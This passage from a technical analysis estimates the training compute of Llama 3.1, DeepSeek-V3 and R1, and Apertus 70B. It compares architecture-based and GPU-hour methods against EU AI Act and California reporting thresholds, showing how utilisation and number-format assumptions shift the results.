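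A rough ceiling is possible from the figures that Meta gives. Meta used more than 25 million synthetic examples, and the average fine-tuning example was 846 tokens long, of which the final answer took up 310. Suppose that Meta trained on all 25 million in every round:

6 rounds × (25 × 10^6 × 846) tokens × (6 × 405 × 10^9) ≈ 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP.

Suppose also that the 405B model wrote 30 answers for each example:

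(25 × 10^6 × 30 × 310) tokens × (2 × 405 × 10^9) ≈ 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

Together that is 5 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1.3% of pre-training. (The 0.7 million hours in the table above are based on the assumption that the model reached only 10% of peak speed when generating answers.) The last step in each round, preference tuning, trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers and took even less compute. Erben and colleagues calculated that it took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP for Tülu 405B, a fine-tuned version of the same model. To reach 10^26 FLOP through synthetic data alone, the model would have had to generate more than 70 trillion tokens, several times as many as it was trained on.

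The EU exempts research runs, and counting them would change the estimate little. To choose the model's size, Meta trained small models with budgets of up to 10^22 FLOP each. A hundred runs at the top of that range would add less than 3% to the total.

A mistake about scope could push the model's compute estimate above 10^26. Meta averaged the parameters of several versions of the model during fine-tuning, and the EU rules count the compute behind every model that goes into a merger. Counting the shared pre-training run once for each version would give 1.1 × 10^26 with only three versions. Erben and colleagues recommend counting a shared base model once, which must be right because the chips performed those operations only once.

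### Whether chip-time at peak speed is a defensible total

The last row of the utilisation table uses the Frontier Model Forum's hardware formula, which leaves out utilisation. The formula gives 1.10 × 10^26 for the model, above California's threshold, while every sound count gives roughly half the threshold or less. Could a developer report the higher figure, or could a critic hold Meta to it?

A developer could make a case for using the hardware-based figure. The Forum calls both of its methods "valid" and doesn't say that the hardware-based one is only for screening. California prescribes no method. The figure can only be too high, so a cautious developer might see no harm in using it.

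But California's threshold is a number of operations, and the chips never performed about 63% of the operations in this total. The total also exceeds the fuller count by 170%, far beyond the Forum's 5% limit on approximations. Even the short formula slightly exceeds that limit for Llama 3.1 405B, since it leaves out about 6%. And because this method doesn't count the operations the chips performed, a developer can't use it to exclude recomputed activations, as the Forum wants.

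The result is also sensitive to small changes in the hours counted. At 16-bit peak speed, the figure passes 10^26 once a run uses more than 28.1 million H100-hours, and Meta's model card lists only 10% more than that. If Meta had excluded 9% of the hours as downtime, the figure for the same model would have been just below the threshold. Meta attributed 35 of its interruptions to network switches and cables. Such failures can raise the total without adding any training, so the total does not measure how much training the model received.

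Used as a first check, the method shows only that Llama 3.1 405B's training compute could conceivably exceed 10^26 operations. A closer estimate is about 4 × 10^25. A developer that relied only on the first check would take on duties that California's law does not impose for this model.

Reporting the higher figure would not change the model's own status in the EU, since the model is above 10^25 FLOP either way. It could still affect companies that modify the model, because they normally become providers only if they use more than a third of the original compute. That threshold is about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP by the fuller count and 3.7 × 10^25 by chip-time at peak speed, so a company that used 2 × 10^25 FLOP to modify the model would be a provider under the first figure but not the second.

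## DeepSeek-V3: how the number format changes the hardware-based estimate

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with 16-bit numbers, but DeepSeek did most of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers. A chip's peak speed is twice as high at 8 bits as at 16, so anyone estimating V3's training compute from GPU-hours has to decide which peak to use. A count based on the model's design gives about a third of the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but a hardware-based estimate that looks reasonable at first comes within 1% of it.

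The inputs come from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

| Input | Published value |
|---|---|
| Parameters | 671 billion in total, 37 billion active |
| Pre-training tokens | 14.8 trillion |
| Chips | 2,048 H800s |
| GPU-hours for pre-training | 2,664,000 |
| GPU-hours for lengthening the context | 119,000 |
| GPU-hours for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 5,000 |
| GPU-hours in total | 2,788,000 |

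The H800 is a version of the H100 that NVIDIA modified to comply with US export controls. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, a follow-up paper from DeepSeek (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), the H800 has slower links to neighbouring chips and is slower with 64-bit numbers, which matter little in AI training. Its 8-bit and 16-bit peaks should therefore match the H100's. The paper's figures support this: a training speed of 385 trillion operations per second is 38.94% of the 16-bit peak, so the peak is about 989 trillion.

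The pre-training hours exactly equal DeepSeek's figure of 180,000 hours per trillion tokens multiplied by 14.8 trillion tokens, so DeepSeek may have calculated the total from a constant rate instead of adding up its logs. If so, the total leaves out any time lost to faults, whereas Meta's hours for Llama 3.1 405B probably include it.

### From the design

With active parameters, the short formula gives

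6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) = 3.29 × 10^24 FLOP.

A fuller count is about 20% higher. Zhao and colleagues put the work at 250 billion FLOP per token, against 222 billion in the short formula, which makes 3.70 × 10^24 for pre-training. Most of the difference is attention. The model has 61 layers with 128 attention heads each. For every earlier token, each head multiplies 192 pairs of numbers to compare the two tokens and another 128 to combine their information. Counting the backward pass as well, that is

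6 × 61 × 128 × (192 + 128) ≈ 1.5 × 10^7 FLOP per earlier token.

DeepSeek trained V3 on sequences of about 4,000 tokens, so each token attends to about 2,000 earlier ones on average. Attention therefore adds about 31 billion FLOP per token, or 14% of the short formula's figure. For Llama 3.1 405B, attention added only 4%, even though the sequences were twice as long.

Two more pieces of work belong in the total:

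- **Predicting a second token.** During training, an extra layer predicted the token after the next one. If that layer has the same design as the others, it used about 1.6 billion parameters per token, including a second pass through the model's output layer. That adds 6 × (1.6 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP. The figure of 250 billion FLOP per token probably leaves this out, since the main model accounts for all of it.
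- **Lengthening the context.** After pre-training, DeepSeek trained the model on about 63 billion tokens in stretches of 32,000 and another 63 billion in stretches of 128,000. These are under 1% of all tokens, but attention is expensive at such lengths, so they add about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, or 3%.

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning took 5,000 GPU-hours, too few to noticeably affect the total, which is about 3.95 × 10^24 FLOP. If that is the true amount, the short formula's 3.29 × 10^24 is still an acceptable report, because the true amount is allowed to be up to 30% above the reported one.

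DeepSeek also recomputed some activations to save memory. The main part of this recomputation comes to about 10^23 FLOP, based on the published dimensions. A provider may leave this compute out of its estimate.

### Why the total number of parameters gives the wrong answer

Someone who puts all 671 billion parameters into the formula gets

6 × (671 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) = 5.96 × 10^25 FLOP,

which is 18 times the correct figure and six times the European threshold. The mistake is easy to make, because the European Commission's guidelines define the parameters in the formula as the "total number of model parameters". But the guidelines offer that formula only for dense models. For V3 the general rule applies, which covers only operations that the model performs.

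In V3, most parameters perform no operations for a given token. The model has 58 mixture-of-experts layers, each with 256 experts to which the router can send a token. Each expert consists of three tables of 2,048 × 7,168 numbers, so together they hold

58 × 256 × 3 × 2,048 × 7,168 ≈ 654 billion parameters.

The router sends each token to 8 of the 256 routed experts in a layer. Across all layers, the selected experts contain about 20 billion parameters. Adding the 17 billion parameters outside the routed experts gives the published figure of 37 billion parameters used per token.

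The GPU-hours also rule out the higher figure of 5.96 × 10^25 operations. Even with every chip running at its 8-bit peak, 2.788 million GPU-hours allow at most 1.99 × 10^25 operations, a third of that figure. A regulator could make this check without knowing anything about the model's design.

### From the GPU-hours

At the 50% utilisation that the European Commission assumes in its examples, the two peaks give

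16-bit: 2.788 × 10^6 × 3,600 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.50 = 4.96 × 10^24 FLOP

8-bit: 2.788 × 10^6 × 3,600 × 1,979 × 10^12 × 0.50 = 9.93 × 10^24 FLOP.

The 8-bit figure is 0.7% below the threshold, and assuming 51% instead of 50% would put it above.

Neither result is very informative about the model until the assumed 50% utilisation has been checked. Dividing the short formula's 3.29 × 10^24 by what the chips could have done at full speed gives an implied utilisation of 33% of the 16-bit peak, or about 17% of the 8-bit peak. Both percentages describe the same chips working at the same speed, so each gives the same total when multiplied by its own peak. An error arises when someone multiplies a utilisation typical of 16-bit training by the 8-bit peak.

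The estimate of 9.93 × 10^24 is three times the short formula's result. A factor of 2 comes from changing the peak without changing the utilisation, and a factor of 1.5 comes from guessing a utilisation of 50% when the implied figure at 16 bits is 33%.

DeepSeek knew its training speed, which Zhao and colleagues give as 38.94% of the 16-bit peak, although the model did most of its arithmetic at 8 bits. (They also give 43.73%, which includes comparisons with later tokens that the model never uses.) The table shows the estimates from combining the 38.94% utilisation, or an assumed one, with each peak.

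| Peak used | Utilisation | Estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 38.94%, as DeepSeek measured it | 3.87 × 10^24 |
| 8-bit | 19.5%, the same speed as a share of this peak | 3.87 × 10^24 |
| 16-bit | 50%, assumed | 4.96 × 10^24 |
| 8-bit | 38.94%, a mismatch | 7.73 × 10^24 |
| 8-bit | 50%, assumed | 9.93 × 10^24 |
| 8-bit | 100%, no utilisation factor | 1.99 × 10^25 |

The total from the measured speed nearly matches the fuller count from the design. This agreement is partly circular, as it would be for any measured speed, but it shows that the published hours, speed and design are consistent.

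The last row follows the Frontier Model Forum's hardware formula, which has no utilisation factor. The formula gives 9.93 × 10^24 with the 16-bit peak, just below the threshold, and twice as much with the 8-bit peak. The choice of number format alone would determine whether the model exceeds the threshold.

The formats are easy to mix up in outside estimates. A comment in *artemium's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, combines an 8-bit peak of 1,400 trillion operations per second with an assumed utilisation of 40% and 2.8 million GPU-hours. Those inputs give 5.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about 1.7 times the short formula's result. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* avoids the problem by first calculating compute from the model's design, which gives 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and then working out the utilisation. The result is 23%, because the article assumes a slower version of the H800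 with an 8-bit peak of 1,500 trillion operations per second. Zhao and colleagues name the faster version, for which the same calculation gives 17%.

The published or implied utilisation of the training run is 17%, 23%, 33%, 39% or 44%, depending on which peak is used and which operations are counted. Applying Epoch AI's 23% to the 16-bit peak would give 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is too low to be an acceptable report.

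### Why 8-bit training did not double the speed

Halving the number of bits usually doesn't double the speed of training, because only the arithmetic gets faster. The same 50% utilisation is therefore usually not a reasonable assumption for both formats. Suppose a chip spends half of each second calculating at its full 16-bit speed and the other half waiting for data, so its utilisation is 50%. At 8 bits, the calculation takes a quarter of a second, but the waiting may still take half a second. The chip would then finish the same work in 0.75 seconds, training the model a third faster but using only 33% of its 8-bit peak.

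Communication, idle time and imprecise arithmetic all slowed V3's training. A token's experts often sit on different chips, so the chips have to exchange a lot of data at every layer. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, this exchange would have taken about as long as the calculations. DeepSeek ran the two at the same time, but had to reserve 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for communication. Chips also sat idle for about 2 of the 20 seconds in each training step, waiting for others to finish. The H800's 8-bit circuits also add up long sums too imprecisely, so DeepSeek regularly moved partial sums to slower, more precise circuits.

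DeepSeek measured an average of 385 trillion operations per second per chip. Meta's chips reached 400 trillion with 16-bit numbers and a dense model, which needs less communication between chips. For the estimate of 9.93 × 10^24 operations to be right, DeepSeek's chips would need to have averaged 989 trillion per second, more than two and a half times the measured rate.

V3's training also didn't run entirely at 8 bits. DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for most of the large multiplications, in both the forward and the backward pass. It kept higher precision, mostly 16 bits, for these parts:

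- attention
- the table of token embeddings
- the output layer
- the router that chooses the experts
- normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the model in a suitable range.

Attention and the output layer account for nearly all the higher-precision arithmetic and about 15% of all operations. If the other 85% can run at 1,979 trillion operations per second and this 15% at 989 trillion, the combined peak is about 1,720 trillion, arguably the most accurate peak for this model. DeepSeek's measured speed is 22% of that peak, which again gives 3.87 × 10^24 FLOP. Assuming 50% utilisation would give 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP, so choosing the peak more carefully does little to improve the estimate if the utilisation is still a guess.

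### The advice to use the smallest format

The European Commission's only example with an H100 uses the chip's 16-bit peak. Following that example for V3 gives an estimate of 4.96 × 10^24 FLOP. Erben and colleagues suggest using the peak of the smallest format when a chip uses several formats during training. For V3, this points to the 8-bit peak and an estimate of 9.93 × 10^24 FLOP, if utilization is still assumed to be 50%.

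Their reason is that monitoring software measures how busy a chip is but can't separate a 16-bit training job from an 8-bit text-generation job on the same chip. A regulator who sees only the combined figure does not know which peak applies to which part of the work. The smallest format has the highest peak, so using that peak may overstate the total but is unlikely to understate it. Erben and colleagues think it is better to err on the high side, since the threshold exists to identify models that may be risky.

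That advice makes sense when nobody can separate a chip's workload by number format, but DeepSeek knew which of V3's operations ran in which format and measured the speed of the whole run. The advice is also harmless if the provider measures utilisation against the same 8-bit peak, as the table shows. It causes errors only when combined with a utilisation figure borrowed from 16-bit training. Measured against the 8-bit peak, V3's utilisation is at or slightly below the bottom of the usual range of 20% to 60%. Assuming 60% would give 1.19 × 10^25 FLOP and put the model over the threshold.

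Erben and colleagues also recommend combining the two methods by taking their harmonic mean, an average that stays closer to the lower number. For 3.29 × 10^24 and 9.93 × 10^24, the harmonic mean is 4.94 × 10^24. If the fuller count of 3.95 × 10^24 is right, that would be an acceptable figure to report, but only because averaging reduces the error. They also say that earlier work found the two methods to agree within a factor of 2, and that a large difference calls for a more detailed calculation. The factor of 3 here is a good reason to check the inputs before averaging.

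### Which estimates could be acceptable reports

Under the Commission's error margin, two acceptable estimates of the same true amount can differ by a factor of at most 1.86. The estimates of 3.29 × 10^24 and 9.93 × 10^24 differ by a factor of 3.02, so at least one of them is outside the margin, whatever the true amount is.

| Reported estimate (FLOP) | True amounts for which it is acceptable |
|---|---|
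| 3.29 × 10^24 | 2.30 to 4.27 × 10^24 |
| 4.96 × 10^24 | 3.47 to 6.45 × 10^24 |
| 9.93 × 10^24 | 6.95 × 10^24 to 1.29 × 10^25 |

The fuller count of 3.95 × 10^24 lies within the first two ranges and far outside the third. A report based on the short formula would therefore be acceptable, as would one that assumed 50% of the 16-bit peak. The 16-bit report is acceptable only because the fuller count includes attention and the other extras. If the true amount were the short formula's 3.29 × 10^24, a report of 4.96 × 10^24 would be too high.

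If the true amount is 3.95 × 10^24, acceptable reports range from 3.0 to 5.6 × 10^24. The LessWrong estimate is almost exactly at the upper end. None of these values is near the 10^25 threshold, so DeepSeek could not move V3 across it by choosing a different method. DeepSeek has less room for error with its later model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is only about 3% below the threshold.

### Adding the training of R1

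In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that it made by training V3's base version further to reason through problems step by step. Under the EU rules, the compute behind the base model counts towards R1's total. DeepSeek did not disclose the cost of the additional training until a later version of the R1 paper appeared in *Nature*, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), lists three items:

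| Work | H800-hours |
|---|---|
| Training R1-Zero, an earlier version that learned by reinforcement learning alone | 101,000 |
| Creating data for fine-tuning | 5,000 |
| Training R1 itself | 41,000 |
| Total | 147,000 |

That adds 5.3% to V3's hours. If the chips had run as fast as in pre-training, the additional training would have taken 147,000 × 3,600 × 385 × 10^12 ≈ 2.0 × 10^23 FLOP, and R1's total would be about 4.2 × 10^24. The true figure is probably lower, because reinforcement learning generates a lot of text, which usually leaves chips waiting for data from memory. Even if every chip had run at its 8-bit peak throughout, the additional training would have taken 1.05 × 10^24 FLOP, and R1's total would be 5.0 × 10^24, half the threshold.

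The additional hours raise the mismatched estimate, which uses the 8-bit peak and an assumed 50% utilization, from 9.93 × 10^24 to 1.05 × 10^25. This method would put V3 below the threshold and R1 above it, although the actual figure for both is about 4 × 10^24.

It is debatable whether all 147,000 hours count. R1 started from V3's base version, not from R1-Zero, but DeepSeek cleaned up some of R1-Zero's answers and used them to train R1. A provider could argue that R1-Zero was a parent model in distillation, and the EU exempts the training of parent models. That would leave 46,000 additional hours and lower the mismatched estimate to 1.01 × 10^25, still just above the threshold. The sound estimates would hardly change.

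Before DeepSeek published the GPU-hours for R1-Zero, Epoch AI had estimated the model's compute from the training procedure. It assumed about 8,000 training steps, each with 1,024 questions, 64 answers per question and 4,000 tokens per answer, which gave 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP. It warned that the number of questions and answers was the most uncertain part. The estimate appears much too high, because the published 101,000 H800-hours could produce that many operations only at 85% of the 8-bit peak. In a smaller experiment with a 32-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek used 512 answers per step instead of Epoch AI's 65,536. If DeepSeek also used 512 for R1-Zero, Epoch AI's method would give only about 5 × 10^21 FLOP.

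Those two figures differ by a factor of more than 100, far more than the two counting methods' estimates for V3 do. The difference doesn't affect R1's legal status, because even the higher figure is only 6% of the threshold.

The published hours leave out DeepSeek's research, which the EU also exempts. In one of the larger experiments, DeepSeek trained a model about the size of V3's predecessor, DeepSeek-V2, on roughly 1 trillion tokens, once in 8-bit and once in 16-bit format, to compare the results. At the 155 billion FLOP per token that Zhao and colleagues give for DeepSeek-V2, the two runs took about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP. That is probably more than all of R1's additional training, but adding it would still leave R1's total below half the threshold.

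## Llama 3.1 70B and Apertus 70B: when assumed utilisation crosses the threshold

Llama 3.1 70B is the middle model in its family, below Llama 3.1 405B. A Swiss public consortium of ETH Zurich, EPFL and the national supercomputing centre CSCS released Apertus 70B in September 2025. Both are dense models with about 70 billion parameters, trained on about 15 trillion tokens. By the short formula, each took a little under two thirds of the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. But an outsider who estimates compute from GPU-hours and assumes an ordinary utilisation can easily put either model above the threshold.

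The Llama figures come from Meta's model card, and the Apertus figures come from the developers' technical report, *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025).

| Input | Llama 3.1 70B | Apertus 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | "15T+" | 15 trillion |
| Chips | H100s | GH200s, 2,048 at first and later 4,096 |
| GPU-hours | 7.0 million | around 6 million |
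| Speed | not on the card | 723 tokens per second per chip |
| Developer's own total | not on the card | 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP |

A GH200 combines a CPU with a GPU of the same generation as the H100. Its peak 16-bit speed is practically the same as the H100's, so 989 trillion operations per second works for both models.

### From the design

For both models, the short formula with the rounded inputs gives

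6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

The published dimensions of Apertus allow a more exact parameter count. Each of its 80 layers has about 151 million parameters for attention and 705 million for the rest, and the two tables that turn tokens into numbers and back together have 2.1 billion. The total is 70.6 billion parameters, which gives a compute estimate of 6.35 × 10^24 FLOP.

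The developers' own figure, 6.74 × 10^24, is 6% higher because they used a short program that adds up the operations in each part of the model. Working through its terms by hand gives the same result. The program assumes that each token attends to all 4,096 tokens in its sequence, but the model never uses the later ones. Counting only the earlier tokens gives 6.50 × 10^24.

A fuller count adds more for Llama 3.1 70B than for Apertus 70B because Meta trained on longer sequences. Both models have 80 layers and a width of 8,192, so attention takes 12 × 80 × 8,192 ≈ 7.9 million FLOP for each earlier token. In a sequence of 8,192 tokens, this averages 3.2 × 10^10 FLOP per token, or 8% of the short formula's estimate. In a sequence of 131,072 tokens, it averages 5.2 × 10^11, which is more than the rest of the computation per token.

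Meta's description of long-context training, with about 800 billion tokens, concerns the 405B model. The 70B model can handle equally long texts, so suppose that it went through the same stages, that the 15 trillion tokens include them, and that all 800 billion tokens came in stretches of the full length. Attention then adds

(14.2 × 10^12 × 3.2 × 10^10) + (0.8 × 10^12 × 5.2 × 10^11) ≈ 8.7 × 10^23 FLOP,

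for a total of about 7.2 × 10^24. If the model instead has 70.6 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, like the 405B model, the total is 7.5 × 10^24. Both figures are probably somewhat high, since most of the long-context stages used shorter stretches. With no long stretches at all, 15 trillion tokens would take 6.8 × 10^24.

### From the GPU-hours

At their 16-bit peak, the chips that trained Llama 3.1 70B could have done

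7.0 × 10^6 × 3,600 × 989 × 10^12 = 2.49 × 10^25 operations.

Dividing the threshold by this number gives the break-even utilisation, above which the hardware-based estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP:

10^25 ÷ (2.49 × 10^25) ≈ 40.1%.

The estimate crosses the threshold near 40% utilisation, which is probably also the most natural guess. Epoch AI's typical range for large runs is 30% to 50%, and Meta reported 38% to 43% for Llama 3.1 405B. Benchmarks of an older dense model with 70 billion parameters give similar figures. Wizwand's *LLM Training on Llama2-70B (64 x H100-8)*, a page that collects such results, lists utilisations from 34.7% to 47.2% for four software packages on 512 H100s. Applied to Meta's 7.0 million GPU hours, these utilisations give 8.6 × 10^24 to 1.18 × 10^25 FLOP.

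Assuming exactly 40% utilisation gives an estimate of 9.97 × 10^24 operations for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.3% below the threshold. The estimate would exceed the threshold if the chip's peak were rounded to 1,000 trillion operations per second, or if the true total were 7.05 million GPU-hours, which Meta might have rounded to 7.0 million.

The table gives the estimates for both models. Apertus has two columns because its developers published two figures that can be used to calculate GPU-hours.

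| Assumed utilisation | Llama 3.1 70B, 7.0 million hours | Apertus 70B, 6 million hours | Apertus 70B, 8.8 million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 6.2 × 10^24 | 5.3 × 10^24 | 7.9 × 10^24 |
| 30% | 7.5 × 10^24 | 6.4 × 10^24 | 9.5 × 10^24 |
| 40% | 9.97 × 10^24 | 8.5 × 10^24 | 1.26 × 10^25 |
| 50% | 1.25 × 10^25 | 1.07 × 10^25 | 1.57 × 10^25 |
| Break-even utilisation | 40% | 47% | 32% |

At an assumed utilisation of 50%, the figure in the European Commission's worked examples, the estimate in every column is above the threshold. But the short formula implies a utilisation of only 25% for Llama 3.1 70B. For Apertus, the developers' own compute total implies 32% with the lower number of hours and 21% with the higher one.

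### How many hours Apertus took

The figure of around 6 million GPU-hours is too low for this purpose, as Hernández-Cano and colleagues point out, because it leaves out the time spent loading the model, the slow early period, failures and downtime. It is close to the 5.8 million GPU-hours needed to process 15 trillion tokens at the measured speed of 723 tokens per second per chip.

The figure of 8.8 million chip-hours comes from a different statement in the same report. The developers estimate that, with a working set-up, someone could realistically train the model in about 90 days on 4,096 chips, including overheads (90 × 24 × 4,096 ≈ 8.8 million). They based their electricity figure of 5 GWh on the same scenario, so an outsider working backwards from it would get the higher of the two chip-hour figures.

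The real total was probably in between. The team trained on 2,048 chips for the first 4.4 trillion tokens and then on 4,096. At the measured speed, this schedule would take 76 days. Coles, Schuppli and colleagues (2026), the engineers who ran the machine, report in *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* that the production run lasted roughly three months and used over 6 million GPU-hours. If three months means 90 days and the team held its chips throughout, the total was about 6.8 million GPU-hours, nearly the same as Meta's 7.0 million. The short formula then implies a utilisation of 26% for Apertus, compared with 25% for Llama 3.1 70B.

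That agreement depends on how much error "roughly" allows, but it suggests that Meta's figure is not very unusual. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens may simply take about 7 million GPU-hours when lost time is included.

### Why the utilisation was low

The evidence for Apertus is fairly good. At 723 tokens per second, each chip did about 3.2 × 10^14 useful operations per second, or 33% of its peak by the developers' count. Utilisation was therefore well below 40% even when training ran without problems.

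Much of this loss came from scale. Hernández-Cano and colleagues ran the same training job on between 32 and 4,096 chips, and the 4,096-chip run was 80% as efficient as perfect scaling. If that 80% is relative to the 32-chip run, each chip in that run processed about 900 tokens per second, which is 41% of peak. The same model on the same type of chip can therefore run at 41% or 33% utilisation, depending on how many chips have to exchange data.

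The other losses came from interruptions and faults. Coles and colleagues saw the speed vary widely in the early production runs and traced the problems to storage, GPU drivers, the Linux kernel and the network. A fault in a driver feature that moves data between the two kinds of memory flooded some processor cores with interrupts, so the engineers switched the feature off. They also moved the training data from hard disks to faster solid-state storage. These problems can help explain a low average over all the hours, but not the 33%, which the developers measured after fixing them. Saving copies of the model accounts for little of the lost time, since it took only a few seconds for every 250 training steps.

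There is less evidence for Llama 3.1 70B because Meta published speeds only for the 405B model. If the 70B model had run equally fast, at about 400 trillion operations per second per chip, the fuller count of 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP would have taken 5.0 million chip-hours, leaving 2.0 million of the reported chip-hours unexplained.

Interruptions may explain some of the difference. If they took up 8% of the hours, as seems plausible for the 405B model, they account for about 0.6 million hours.

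Fine-tuning is another candidate, because the card describes its hours as the total GPU time "required for training each model", while its token count covers only pre-training. The copy of the card in NVIDIA's *Llama 3.1 70B* adds that Meta ran fine-tuning, annotation and evaluation on its production machines. Neither passage makes clear whether the 7.0 million hours include this work, but fine-tuning is probably too small to matter much. Scaling down the ceiling for the 405B model gives about 5.3 × 10^22 FLOP for fine-tuning and 3.3 × 10^22 for generating the answers. Fine-tuning would take about 37,000 GPU-hours at 40% of peak, and generating the answers would take about 91,000 even at 10% of peak, for a total of around 130,000.

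Extra training tokens are an unlikely explanation. The figure "15T+" sets no upper limit, but the short formula would imply 40% utilisation only if Meta had trained the 70B model on almost 24 trillion tokens. Meta used 15.6 trillion for its largest model.

That leaves about 1.3 million hours. The simplest guess is that the chips ran slower than in the 405B run. An average of about 320 trillion operations per second, or 32% of peak, would account for the remaining hours and is close to the speed the Apertus team measured. This is conjecture, and a comparison with Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model in the family, counts against it as a complete explanation. The card lists 1.46 million hours for that model, for which the short formula implies a utilisation of only 14%, compared with 25% for the 70B model and 35% for the 405B.

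The 8-billion-parameter version of Apertus processed 6,960 tokens per second per chip, which is 34% of peak, so small models aren't necessarily slow to train. Attention explains only a few percentage points of the gap for Llama 3.1 8B. Perhaps Meta spent less effort tuning the smaller runs, or perhaps its hours include other work that doesn't shrink with the model. The model card doesn't give enough information to tell, though Meta could check its logs.

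### What a provider knows and an outsider does not

Meta is much less uncertain about its own model than an outsider is. It knows how many tokens it used and the length of each sequence, so its main choice is whether to use the short formula or add the compute for attention. Its logs should give the same answer. An outsider who has only the GPU-hours and uses Epoch AI's typical utilisation range gets a quite different estimate.

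| Model | Provider with complete records (FLOP) | Outsider assuming 30% to 50% (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 to 7.2 × 10^24 | 7.5 × 10^24 to 1.25 × 10^25 |
| Apertus 70B, 6 million hours | 6.35 to 6.74 × 10^24 | 6.4 × 10^24 to 1.07 × 10^25 |

For Llama 3.1 70B, the two ranges do not overlap. The outsider's hardware-based range is wide but still excludes the correct value, because the run's utilisation was below the range usually assumed. An outsider who knows the parameter and token counts should use those instead. The hardware-based range is useful mainly for models whose developers do not disclose the design or the dataset size.

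Meta could not use the outsider's 50% in its own report, even though the Commission uses the same figure. The Commission asks for a provider's best judgement, and a provider that has measured 25% does not believe 50%. The error margin also rules out 50%, whatever the provider believes. If the hours and the peak are correct, the true utilisation must be between 0.7 and 1.3 times the assumed one, so assuming 50% requires a true utilisation of at least 35%. On the short formula, the most that Meta could assume for this model is 25.3% ÷ 0.7 ≈ 36%, which gives 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP.

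A provider that estimates compute before training cannot yet check its estimate against measured utilisation. The Commission's hardware formula allows utilisation "achieved or expected", and 40% would be a fair expectation for a 70-billion-parameter model on H100s. The Apertus team would have measured about that in a test on 32 chips. A company that reserves 7.0 million H100-hours and expects 41% utilisation would forecast 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, so it should expect the model to exceed the threshold.

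This freedom is limited because hours, utilisation and tokens depend on one another. At 40% utilisation, training on 15 trillion tokens takes only 4.4 million hours by the short formula. A company that has settled on 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens therefore can't also forecast 7.0 million productive hours at 40%, unless it plans to use the other 2.6 million for something else. The forecast of 1.02 × 10^25 is consistent only if the company intends to train for all 7.0 million hours, which at 40% utilisation means about 24 trillion tokens.

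The Apertus team first planned to train on 9 trillion tokens, then extended the run to 15 trillion. This was easy because the training schedule did not require a fixed end point. The short formula gives 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP for the original plan, and reporting that figure is acceptable only if the true amount is at most 5.0 × 10^24. The final model took at least 6.35 × 10^24. A provider could therefore have made an honest early estimate that ended up far outside the margin, even using the architecture-based method, which does not require guessing utilisation.

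After training, the early forecast is no longer the provider's best judgement. A company that reserved 7.0 million GPU-hours, measured 25% utilisation and stopped training at 15 trillion tokens knows that its model used about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, plus the compute for attention.

### Just below the range where the choice matters

A reported total above 10^25 FLOP is acceptable only if the true amount is more than 7 × 10^24. The short formula gives 6.3 × 10^24, which is 10% below that level, and the Apertus developers' figure of 6.74 × 10^24 is 4% below it. If the true amount is 6.74 × 10^24, the highest acceptable report is 9.6 × 10^24. On these figures, neither provider could report a total above the threshold, whichever method it used.

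For Apertus this result is reasonably secure. The developers calculated compute as if every sequence had 4,096 tokens, although they later trained the model on sequences of up to 65,536. If that training came on top of the 15 trillion tokens, it would have taken nearly 400 billion tokens at the full length to raise the total from 6.74 to 7 × 10^24. The developers' total also includes each token's comparisons with later tokens, and leaving these out would put it further below 7 × 10^24.

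For Llama 3.1 70B the result is less certain because attention makes up more of the computation. The fuller counts range from 6.8 to 7.5 × 10^24, on both sides of 7 × 10^24. If the true amount is 7.2 × 10^24, the highest acceptable report is 1.02 × 10^25, which is what an assumed utilisation of 41% produces. An early forecast at that level could therefore be within the margin. The Commission's 50% produces 1.25 × 10^25, which would be within the margin only if the true amount were at least 8.7 × 10^24, more than any of the fuller counts.

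The consortium has since trained Apertus further. CSCS (2026) announced version 1.5 in July 2026, and Swiss AI's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, the model card for the new family, puts the additional training of the 70B model at 2 trillion tokens. The new version started from the old one's parameters, so the earlier compute counts too:

6 × (70.6 × 10^9) × (17 × 10^12) ≈ 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

The developers' earlier method, applied to all 17 trillion tokens, would give about 7.6 × 10^24. Both figures are close enough to the threshold that acceptable reports can fall on either side of it, and the highest acceptable report is now between 1.03 and 1.09 × 10^25. The model is still well below 10^25 by any careful count, so a provider would report a figure above the threshold only by making a generous assumption.

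The provider of Apertus would have little reason to favour an estimate above the threshold. Under the AI Act, providers of open-source models can be exempt from some documentation duties, but not if the model poses systemic risk. With a total above the threshold, the provider of an open model like Apertus could therefore lose that exemption and take on safety duties.

Apertus's public EU paperwork does not give its training compute. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) follows the Commission's template, which covers data and has no field for compute. In AIAL's *Apertus* (2026), researchers gave the summary for the first version the highest marks of any they had assessed up to then. Even when a provider fills in the form almost perfectly, outsiders have to work out the compute from the parameters and tokens.

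## Llama 4 Maverick: whether a teacher model's work counts

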